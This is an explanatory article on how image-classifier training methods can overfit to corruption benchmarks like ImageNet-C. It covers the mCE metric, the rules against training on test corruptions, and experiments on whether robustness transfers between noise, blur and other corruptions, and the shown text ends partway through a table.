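# Overfitting to image corruption benchmarks and tests on held-out corruptions

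## What is a corruption benchmark, and how can a method overfit to one?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories. Researchers mostly train and test classifiers on clean photographs, but the ones classifiers are used on in practice may be grainy, out of focus, foggy or heavily compressed. Such changes, called corruptions, alter the low-level appearance of an image but leave the depicted object recognisable. Classifiers often misclassify corrupted images that people recognise easily. A corruption benchmark is a fixed set of artificial corruptions that researchers apply to ordinary test photographs to count how many more mistakes a classifier makes when they are corrupted.

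### How ImageNet-C is built

The standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, is based on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 photographs for validation. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied fifteen corruption algorithms to each validation photograph at five levels of severity, producing 75 altered versions of each one.

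| Group | Test corruptions | Extra corruption for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturate (more or less colour) |

The algorithms are partly random, so each picture gets its own fog cloud, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage. This extra compression matters enough that Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, reported results both on the released files and on a version of twelve corruptions without it. CIFAR-10-C applies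 the same procedure to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

The four extra corruptions don't count toward the official score. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied them so that researchers could compare versions of a model without using the fifteen scored ones. Later papers are inconsistent about this split. *SwordBench* (2026) and *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) count all nineteen as the benchmark, while *BIRD* (2025) trains on the fifteen and holds out the four.

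### How researchers score it

Some corruptions are harder than others, and the official metric adjusts for this by comparing every classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}$ for a classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) and the mean corruption error (mCE) are then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c ,$$

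usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Most of the methods below are compared on the network ResNet-50. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of pictures with Gaussian noise, averaged over severities, and ResNet-50 has a CE of 80 there, which corresponds to an error rate of about 71%. For brightness, AlexNet's error rate is 56.5% and ResNet-50 has a CE of 57, or an error rate of about 32%. Over all fifteen corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a plain average error rate of about 61%. It misclassifies 23.9% of clean photographs.

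Because CE divides a network's error by AlexNet's, one percentage point less error on brightness lowers that corruption's CE by 1.8 points, but the same improvement on impulse noise, where AlexNet fails on 92.3% of pictures, lowers it by only 1.1. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) points out that mCE is only one possible averaging scheme. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed another, the relative mCE, which compares how far each network's error rises above its own clean error. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 by this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet, so its better mCE comes mostly from being a better classifier in general.

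Several papers report plain error or accuracy instead. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, use accuracy as their main metric, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both average error and mCE. Others still call the metric mCE but change the denominator. For most of their results, Lopes and colleagues divide by the error of their own baseline network, which therefore scores 1.00. Even with AlexNet in the denominator, mCE values from different papers are not closely comparable. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 in the original paper, 75.3 in Lopes and colleagues' paper and 80.6 in Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), *AugMix*. That spread of about five points is larger than the 3.9 points that Lopes and colleagues gained on the released files with their own training method, so comparisons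 within one paper are safer.

### The rule against training on the test corruptions

ImageNet-C is meant to test how well classifiers handle corruptions they haven't seen before. People can easily recognize objects despite unfamiliar corruptions, such as new Instagram filters, an example Hendrycks and Dietterich give. If a network trained on fog, a good score on fog isn't evidence that it can handle new corruptions, and would lead researchers to overestimate its robustness. The rule is therefore that networks must not train on the test corruptions.

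In the first version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that a network should not train on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they instead discouraged the practice and asked researchers who do it to say so. They also expressly permitted training with other distortions, such as uniform noise. Uniform noise differs from Gaussian noise only in the distribution of the random pixel changes, so the rule discourages training on Gaussian noise but permits training on a very similar distortion.

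### Training methods that compete on the benchmark

Most attempts to improve the score use data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the training images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant direction. Six methods recur in the debate about overfitting.

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) searches for the combinations of simple operations, such as rotation and shearing, that give the highest accuracy on clean validation images. AugMix, from Hendrycks and colleagues, runs a picture through several short random chains of such operations and blends the results with the original. It also penalizes the network when its predictions for the original and the blended copies differ. Patch Gaussian, from Lopes and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise inside a randomly placed square.

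Stylized-ImageNet repaints the training photographs by style transfer. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) introduced it to make networks rely more on object shape than on surface texture. Adversarial noise training (ANT), from Rusak and colleagues, trains the classifier alongside a small second network that keeps searching for the noise most harmful to the classifier. DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), passes training images through an image-to-image network whose weights have been randomly distorted. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 53.6.

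### Three ways to overfit

A method can overfit to ImageNet-C if it trains on the test corruptions or similar ones, or if researchers use the benchmark score to choose the method or its settings.

Training on a test corruption is the easiest form of overfitting to spot. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on pictures with Gaussian noise, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. On the twelve corruptions outside the noise group, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. These averages imply that accuracy on the three noise corruptions went from about 27% to about 59%, so three of the fifteen types supplied more than six of the ten points. The gain of nearly five points on corruptions the network had never trained on is real and not small, but the headline figure overstates it by a factor of two. Rusak and colleagues disclosed the overlap by putting brackets around every score for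 which they judged that the training had covered part of the test set.

Operations that only resemble a test corruption are harder to exclude, because no list of forbidden operations captures them. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square of the image) from the operations available to AugMix, and used no noise or blur. When they tested Patch Gaussian as a rival, they replaced its Gaussian noise with uniform noise to follow the same rule. This version still lowered the CE by 12 points on each of the three noise corruptions, compared with an average of about 5 points on the other twelve, among which fog did not improve at all. Rusak and colleagues' measurements suggest why. They recorded how strong a noise has to be before a network misclassifies the typical picture. For a standard ResNet-50, the thresholds were 39.0 for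 Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise alone raised them to 74.8 and 74.9, so it had in effect trained the network on uniform noise too.

Training augmentations can also resemble a test corruption by accident. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one type of operation at a time, overlaying several randomly transformed copies of each image. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of the training schemes contained. Networks trained with geometric operations did much better than the baseline, while those trained with colour operations did not improve. This is because several slightly shifted copies of a picture look blurred when laid over one another. AugMix also blends copies this way, and in Hendrycks and colleagues' results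 it lowered CE on motion blur from 84 to 66, its second-largest reduction. The largest was on contrast (79 to 58), an operation they had taken care to remove from training. These results do not prove that resemblance caused the improvement on motion blur, since AugMix lowered the error on all fifteen corruptions.

Researchers recognised the problem early. Rusak and colleagues noted that Posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels and which AugMix retains, produces pictures similar to strong JPEG compression. Lopes and colleagues removed contrast and colour operations from AutoAugment but called the process imperfect, because some of the many remaining operations could still correlate with the corruptions. Deciding whether an augmentation is too similar to the test corruptions is partly a matter of judgement. One version of ANT uses independent noise at each pixel, and the other uses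 noise correlated across small patches. Rusak and colleagues put the first version's scores in brackets because it overfits to the noise group, but not the second's, because they considered its noise different enough. Yet both versions are 3.4 points more accurate on all fifteen corruptions than on the twelve without noise, while the untreated network is 3.1 points less accurate. By this comparison, the correlated noise favours the noise corruptions as much as the independent noise does.

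More recent work often handles the problem by removing from training whatever seems too similar to the test corruptions. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) excludes every noise type in its test sets from its noise augmentation. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), on detecting faulty objects in photographs, trains a second model without the operations that resemble its test perturbations and bases its conclusions on that model. It acknowledges that the remaining generic blur and noise may still contribute.

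A method can overfit to a benchmark through selection by score, even if it wasn't designed to resemble the test corruptions. Suppose a team trains thirty variants of a method, none of which uses a test corruption, and publishes the one with the best mCE. That variant will have won partly because it is robust and partly because it happens to suit these fifteen corruptions. Rusak and colleagues compared noise strengths by accuracy on ImageNet-C and kept the best one. They had drawn the candidate strengths from a set inspired by the benchmark's own noise levels. Hendrycks and colleagues changed a setting of Stylized-ImageNet because the change lowered mCE by 0.6 points. They also varied AugMix's own settings and found that mCE hardly changed, which limits how much selection could have improved AugMix's score.

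Lopes and colleagues tried to avoid overfitting to the benchmark by choosing Patch Gaussian's settings for accuracy under Gaussian noise, subject to a minimum clean accuracy. But Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen test corruptions, and they picked this criterion partly because it correlates with mCE. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) follows a stricter procedure, training and validating on clean images and using the corruptions only for the final test. AutoAugment's search also used clean accuracy alone, so ImageNet-C had no part in choosing its policy. However, its original operations include contrast, a test corruption, so a method chosen without the benchmark can still overfit through the operations it trains with.

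The mix of corruptions in the benchmark makes selection worse. According to *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), there is no objective criterion for choosing which corruptions to include, and a benchmark may give some kinds of robustness too much weight. Three of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruption types are pixel noise, so a method that handles little besides noise can still do well on a fifth of the benchmark.

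### A test set with fifteen examples

Mintun and colleagues compare corruption robustness to a second learning task, added to the ordinary one of learning to recognise objects from photographs. In the second task, a model learns to be indifferent to corruptions, with the augmentations as the training set and the corruption types as the test set. Both sets are tiny. Several methods combine only about ten basic operations, and ImageNet-C has fifteen corruption types. With so few examples, standard practice in machine learning would be to use separate sets of corruptions for training, validation and testing.

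Hendrycks and Dietterich's own definition of corruption robustness contains the same two levels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big].$$

The inner term is the probability that the classifier $f$ gives the right label $y$ to a photograph $x$ under corruption $c$. The outer term averages over corruptions, ideally in proportion to how often they occur in the world. ImageNet-C estimates the inner term from 50,000 photographs, with a standard error of at most about 0.2 percentage points. It estimates the outer term from only fifteen corruption types. ResNet-50's plain error ranges from about 32% on brightness to about 77% on impulse noise. If the fifteen types were a random draw from a larger population of corruptions, their mean error would have a standard error of about three points. Comparing two methods on the same corruptions removes some of this uncertainty.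 Testing each corruption at five severities does little to reduce it, because the severities are the same algorithm applied at different strengths.

The analogy is imperfect, and the difference makes the problem worse. A normal test set is a sample from a population that someone can describe. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose their fifteen types as corruptions that occur frequently in natural images, but no complete list of corruptions exists to sample from. How well a score predicts performance on other corruptions therefore depends on what those corruptions are like.

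A method that overfits to ImageNet-C overfits to its corruptions, not its test images. The networks learn from ImageNet's training photographs, while the pictures in ImageNet-C come from the validation set. Mintun and colleagues treat whether classifiers carry over to fresh photographs of the same objects as a separate question. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that networks "memorize the specific corruptions seen during training". A network that has overfitted to ImageNet-C would keep its advantage on 50,000 new photographs under the same fifteen corruptions, but would lose some of it on the old photographs under a sufficiently different sixteenth. Mintun and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten corruptions selected to be dissimilar from the original fifteen.

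## Does training on one corruption protect against others?

Training a classifier on one corruption usually helps with some others, but how many and by how much varies between experiments. In some experiments, accuracy improves only on the trained corruption, while in others, training on a single kind of noise improves accuracy on most of ImageNet-C. Much of this variation comes from how strong the corruptions were and which pairs the researchers compared.

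### Two kinds of noise

The best-known negative result comes from Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They first compared people with networks on twelve kinds of distorted picture. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of sixteen everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. Three standard networks trained on clean photographs did worse than people on most of the distortions, so the researchers tested whether training on distorted pictures would close the gap.

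They trained nine ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the same sixteen categories, each on one kind of picture: ordinary colour, greyscale, reduced contrast, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), phase noise (which scrambles the positions of a picture's frequency components), rotation, salt-and-pepper noise (which turns scattered pixels black or white) or uniform noise. The strength of the distortion was drawn at random for each picture from the levels used in the test. Each network beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. Training on one distortion helped slightly with others in a few cases and did harm in some. On uniform noise and on salt-and-pepper noise, every network stayed close to chance except the one trained on that same noise. Even training on one of these two noises did not protect against the other, although they look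 much alike to people.

Adding a second distortion to the training data changed little. Geirhos and colleagues combined each distortion with uniform noise and trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. Accuracy rose on the distortions used in training and on a few others, but a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with the longer training, so the extra passes may account for most of the gain.

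Finally, they trained two networks on eight of the nine kinds of picture, leaving out uniform noise in one case and salt-and-pepper noise in the other. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight kinds, about as high as the specialists, so the architecture could learn many distortions at once. On the noise left out of training, they scored 11 to 14%. Guessing gives 6.25%, and a specialist trained on that noise scored above 70%. Training on the other eight kinds therefore closed at most an eighth of the gap between guessing and the specialist's accuracy.

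Before adding uniform noise, Geirhos and colleagues converted each picture to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%. A network trained on colour photographs was therefore tested on three changes at once, and its failure can't be blamed on noise alone. Unfamiliar preprocessing doesn't explain the other networks' failures, though. The salt-and-pepper pictures were prepared in the same way, and both sets included a level with no noise, so the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise had already seen grey, low-contrast pictures. It still failed when the noise changed. The networks trained on eight kinds of picture had seen greyscale, low contrast and one of the two noises, and they still failed on the other noise.

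The contrast reduction matters for another reason: it makes the noise stronger relative to the picture. At 30% contrast, pixel values that once ran from 0 to 1 run from 0.35 to 0.65. Uniform noise between $-w$ and $w$ has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{3}$, and dividing by 0.3 gives the equivalent on a full-contrast picture:

$$\sigma_{\text{equivalent}}=\frac{w}{0.3\sqrt{3}} .$$

For $w=0.2$ the equivalent standard deviation is about 0.38, the same as Gaussian noise at the highest severity in ImageNet-C. Three of the eight noise levels were stronger, with $w$ at 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9. The equivalent standard deviation is about 0.67 at $w=0.35$, and 44% of pixels are clipped to black or white at $w=0.9$. The comparison is rough because it assumes that a network can undo a loss of contrast, but much of the training and testing clearly used noise that ImageNet-C doesn't contain.

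### Leaving out one corruption of thirty-one

A larger leave-one-out experiment used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, assembled 31 corruptions of these images and selected fifteen as a benchmark. They took a small network trained on clean digits, trained it further on thirty of the corruptions and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the left-out corruption rose from 90.4% to only 91.7%, compared with 98.0% when the training included all 31.

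The small average gain conceals large changes in both directions. Among the fifteen benchmark corruptions, nine improved and six got worse:

| Left-out corruption | Clean training | Training on the other 30 | Training on this corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (shifting the digit) | 56.3% | 87.4% | 99.1% |
| Canny edges (outlines only) | 67.2% | 74.0% | 99.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 96.6% | 99.3% |
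| Zigzag lines over the digit | 91.8% | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Scale | 96.0% | 85.4% | 99.4% |
| Stripe (inverted band) | 91.5% | 75.4% | 99.3% |

For translation, training on the other corruptions closed almost three quarters of the gap to the specialist. Translation accounts for the whole average gain on the benchmark, because mean accuracy on the other fourteen corruptions fell from 93.1% to 92.5%. Accuracy on the stripe corruption, which inverts the pixels in a vertical band, fell by 16 points even though the training set included images with every pixel inverted.

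Mu and Gilmer concluded that aggressive augmentation does not solve the problem of unseen corruptions. The experiment supports that conclusion for the average over left-out corruptions, but it also shows that individual results can move by 30 points while this average barely changes. Mu and Gilmer chose the benchmark's fifteen corruptions to avoid groups on which networks behave alike, so it contains fewer similar corruptions than a set chosen without that aim.

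### Transfer between kinds of blur

Experiments on blur found much more transfer, some of it in one direction only. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) fine-tuned VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, for three more passes through the data with blurred pictures added. They simulated defocus with a disk-shaped filter, camera shake with random curved paths, and the motion of a subject with a straight line. They counted a prediction as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses, so their accuracies are higher than the usual ones, which count only the first guess.

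| Test pictures | Before fine-tuning | Sharp + defocus (four strengths) | Sharp + camera shake | Strong defocus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 16.1% |
| Strong defocus | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Straight horizontal motion | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 28.0% |

Training on camera shake recovered most of the accuracy lost to defocus, and training on defocus recovered more than half of that lost to camera shake. On straight motion, however, camera-shake training improved accuracy by five points, while defocus training slightly reduced it. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the blur, since defocus removes fine detail equally in all directions, while straight motion removes it only along the line of movement. A single number for each pair of corruptions would not show this asymmetry.

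The last column of the table is also relevant to the noise experiments. A network fine-tuned only on strongly defocused pictures lost most of its ability to recognise sharp ones and did worse on every other blur than before fine-tuning. When the training data also included sharp pictures, accuracy on sharp pictures stayed at 91.0% and accuracy under camera shake rose to 79.6%. Whether training on one corruption helps with others can therefore depend on what else is in the training data.

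### What Gaussian noise training improves

When Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned their ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, they left half of the pictures clean. The gain of nearly five points outside the noise group averages very uneven results. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the five severities, for the standard network and for networks trained with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5) or with adversarial noise training (ANT) using independent noise at each pixel.

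| Corruption | Standard | Gaussian noise training | ANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 65 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | 66 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 64 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 47 |
| Frosted glass blur | 27 | 38 | 37 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 43 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 40 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 36 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | 46 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 44 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 70 |
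| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Elastic deformation | 45 | 50 | 49 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 62 |

Training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy on nine of the twelve corruptions outside the noise group. The largest gains, of 8 to 11 points, were on frosted glass, pixelation, JPEG compression and defocus, all of which damage fine detail. Accuracy did not change on brightness and contrast, and it fell slightly on fog. ANT's results were similar, except for a small gain on contrast. Across the same twelve corruptions, AugMix reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 47.7% for ANT and slightly less for Gaussian noise training.

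Training on Gaussian noise at the benchmark's own strengths transferred less well to other corruptions than training on stronger noise. One network trained at the five strengths that ImageNet-C uses, from 0.08 to 0.38, and another, which differed only in noise strength, trained at 0.5. The first reached 67% on Gaussian noise, nine points more than the second, but only 45.2% on the corruptions outside the noise group, about two points less. The comparison slightly favors the stronger noise, because Rusak and colleagues chose 0.5 based on its ImageNet-C score.

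Transfer also depends on the dataset. On MNIST-C, the same kind of training raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%. Accuracy on fog, which Gaussian noise training lowered on ImageNet-C, rose from 50% to 91%. Accuracy on translation barely changed, from 57% to 56%, although translation gained the most when Mu and Gilmer trained on thirty other corruptions. Training on more kinds of corruption doesn't automatically give more protection against a new one. Training on one gave a larger average gain here than Mu and Gilmer's training on thirty, though with a different network and a lower starting accuracy.

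### Why the noise experiments disagree

Rusak and colleagues found their result surprising because earlier work had found little or no benefit from noise training. They compared it with, among others, a 2019 study in which Ford and colleagues trained a different network, InceptionV3, from scratch. Ford and colleagues added noise to every picture, with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.4, and average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by about four points, from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an InceptionV3 with noise at a standard deviation of 0.4 and gained almost eight points, from 41.6% to 49.5%.

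On the twelve corruptions outside the noise group, Ford and colleagues' network gained 4.0 points on average and Rusak and colleagues' gained 4.9. On the three noise corruptions, the gains were 3.7 and 19.7 points. The two experiments therefore showed fairly similar transfer to unseen corruptions and differed mainly in how much noise training helped with noise.

The conflict is sharper with Geirhos and colleagues, who found that training on salt-and-pepper noise gave no protection against uniform noise, or vice versa. In later work, training on Gaussian noise raised ImageNet-C accuracy under impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 57%. It also protected against uniform noise, as the noise thresholds described earlier show. Networks can therefore, at least sometimes, transfer robustness from one type of pixel noise to another.

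The experiments differ in at least three ways. Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch, used far stronger noise, and gave each specialist network no ordinary colour pictures. Training from scratch is probably not decisive. Rusak and colleagues tried it and report only that the results were worse than with fine-tuning. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, robustness transferred between the ImageNet-C noises in networks trained from scratch on half clean and half noisy pictures. The lack of clean pictures can't be the whole explanation either, because the two networks trained on eight kinds of picture, including ordinary colour photographs, still failed.

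The strength of the noise is therefore the most likely cause, and Rusak and colleagues also point to this difference. Their tuning found that a value near 0.5 worked best, so noise can be too strong or too weak for good transfer. But none of these experiments repeated the 2018 setup with weaker noise and everything else unchanged. Until someone does, the 11 to 14% result is good evidence that transfer can fail completely between similar-looking corruptions, but not that it usually does.

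*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still summarises earlier work as showing that training on specific corruptions fails to generalise to unseen ones, without mentioning the noise experiments that found otherwise.

### The overlapping score

Such results are hard to compare because each study reports transfer in its own units. A five-point gain shows more transfer if training on the test corruption itself gains six points than if it gains fifty. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* introduced the overlapping score, which measures transfer relative to that direct training.

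To compare two corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, researchers train three copies of the same network: a standard one on clean pictures, $m_1$ with $c_1$ added to the training data, and $m_2$ with $c_2$ added. The robustness of a network $m$ to a corruption $c$ is the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps:

$$R_c^{m}=\frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}} .$$

The score is then

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

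Suppose the standard network keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under $c_2$, and the network trained on $c_2$ keeps 90%. If the network trained on $c_1$ keeps 70% under $c_2$, it closes 30 of the 50 points, or 60% of the gap. Under $c_1$, suppose the standard network keeps 50%, the network trained on $c_1$ keeps 75%, and the network trained on $c_2$ keeps 60%. The network trained on $c_2$ then closes 10 of the 25 points, or 40% of the gap. The overlapping score is the average of 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.5. Two identical corruptions score 1, and two corruptions score 0 if training on either gives no protection against the other.

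Applying the formula to the blur results above would give a score of about 0.71, since training on camera shake closed 82% of the gap on strong defocus and training on defocus closed 60% of the gap on camera shake. This is only an illustration, because Vasiljevic and colleagues counted five guesses per picture and used several strengths of defocus in training.

Averaging the two directions hides differences between them. A pair also scores 0.5 when training on one corruption protects fully against the other but the reverse gives no protection. If training on one corruption helps with the other but the reverse does equal harm, the score is 0, the same as for two unrelated corruptions. The score also becomes unstable when direct training on a corruption hardly helps, because the denominator is then close to zero.

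*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* reports the overlapping score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with a hundred categories. The noises overlap strongly with one another, and noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlap significantly. This matches the pattern in Rusak and colleagues' results for individual corruptions. The scores were very similar for two networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, although both are convolutional networks, which process images with small local filters.

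The scores suggest that a gain on ImageNet-C should be larger on corruptions that overlap with many others. The paper checks this by splitting the fifteen corruptions into the eight with the most overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. ANT with locally correlated noise lowered the corruption error by 21 points on the eight and by 5 on the seven. DeepAugment lowered it by 22 and 10, AugMix by 15 and 8, and Stylized-ImageNet by 10 and 5. This fits the prediction, but the standard network also had a higher error on the eight (81 against 73), which left more room for improvement. ANT also trains directly on noise, and the noises are among the eight.

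A more telling check used two candidate corruptions from outside the benchmark that had an overlapping score of zero with all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions. One covers the border of the image with a single shade, and the other covers a square area the same way. If the score predicts transfer, methods that do well on ImageNet-C should not improve on either. Three of the four methods did worse than the standard ResNet-50 on both, with corruption errors 3 to 7 points higher for the border and 6 to 9 points higher for the square. AugMix lowered the error by 3 points on the border but did not improve on the square.

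### Six groups of corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici followed up with a wider set of corruptions in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021). They computed the overlapping score for all 780 pairs among forty corruptions, again with ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100. They then used each corruption's list of scores with the others as its profile, and a clustering algorithm grouped corruptions with similar profiles. They increased the number of groups until the average correlation between profiles within a group exceeded 0.5, which happened at six groups.

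Five of the groups make sense to a human observer: spatial transformations, blurs, changes in lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixed group whose members overlap much less, and Laugros and colleagues expect it to split up if more corruptions are added. The number of groups therefore depends on the forty corruptions they started with and the threshold they chose.

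Groups derived from augmentation experiments with one small network might not apply to other networks. To test this, Laugros and colleagues collected 21 models with different architectures, sizes and training methods, including AugMix, ANT, DeepAugment, adversarial training and training on large amounts of extra data. They measured how much accuracy each model lost on each corruption, then calculated how strongly the losses on each pair of corruptions correlated across models. The average correlation was 0.67 for pairs within a group and 0.10 for pairs from different groups.

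This strongly supports the groups, because most of the 21 models had not trained on these corruptions. It also matters for overfitting, because a method's robustness rank on blur is, on average, almost no guide to its rank on colour distortions. However, the averages hide differences between pairs, and a single correlation from 21 models is uncertain. When the true correlation is zero, the measured value can easily be 0.3 or -0.3. The models were also all convolutional networks. Laugros and colleagues later used the groups to build new benchmarks.

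### Noise and blur in a vision transformer

The evidence on noise and blur is mixed. The two overlap on ImageNet-C, and training on Gaussian noise helped with all four of its blurs, but among the forty corruptions the blurs form a separate group. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, tested this pair on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another.

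They fine-tuned the network on 10,000 pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, each at three strengths, and tested it on 1,000 new pictures. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%, and training on noise likewise improved accuracy on noisy pictures. Training on one corruption changed accuracy on the other minimally at most and did not reduce it, unlike some of the training in the older experiments.

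The result contradicts the 8-point gain that Rusak and colleagues measured on defocus blur after Gaussian noise training, but the difference may not come from the transformer. Gao and colleagues used less than 1% as many images as the full ImageNet training set, and their strongest noise was well below the 0.5 that transferred best in the ResNet-50. The transformer was also pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs and already handled blur well, so it had less to gain. Fine-tuning a convolutional network on the same 10,000 images would show how much of the difference is due to the architecture.

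## Why does robustness carry over between some corruptions and not others?

The most developed explanation concerns spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness or colour changes across an image. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposed that training on noise improves robustness to corruptions that alter fine detail but reduces robustness to those that alter coarse structure. This explains much of the evidence on noise, fog and contrast, but it fails in some cases, and newer work shows that whether it holds depends on the training images.

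### Low and high frequencies

A Fourier transform splits a picture into striped wave patterns and calculates the strength of each. A clear sky that shades gently from top to bottom consists almost entirely of broad stripes, called low frequencies. Fur, fabric and sharp edges also contain narrow stripes, called high frequencies. Most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies.

To see which frequencies a corruption $C$ changes, Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean picture $X$ from the corrupted one and transformed the difference. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Many blurs remove or change fine detail, and their differences also lie mostly at high frequencies. Fog and contrast mainly change low ones. As a summary, the researchers used the high-frequency share of the difference,

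$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2},$$

where $H$ is a filter that removes the lowest frequencies. On CIFAR-10 pictures the filter keeps a 27 × 27 square out of 32 × 32 frequency components, so pure Gaussian noise would score about 0.71.

One hypothesis is that noise makes fine detail unreliable during training, so the network learns to depend on coarse structure. The network should then do better on corruptions that damage fine detail and worse on those that damage coarse structure.

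### Gains and losses by corruption

Yin and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-10-C that replaced Gaussian noise and frost with speckle noise and Gaussian blur. The table shows percent accuracy for four networks, ordered by the gain from noise training. The adversarial network trained on images altered to fool it. Every image given to the last network first went through a low-pass filter that kept only the lowest 22% of frequency components.

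| Test pictures | Standard | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 60 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 |
| Frosted glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 |
| Speckle noise | 70 | 92 | 82 | 75 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 92 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 91 | 85 | 84 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 89 |
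| Snow | 85 | 88 | 83 | 87 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 82 | 83 | 90 |
| Defocus blur | 85 | 84 | 84 | 91 |
| Elastic deformation | 86 | 84 | 82 | 88 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 90 |
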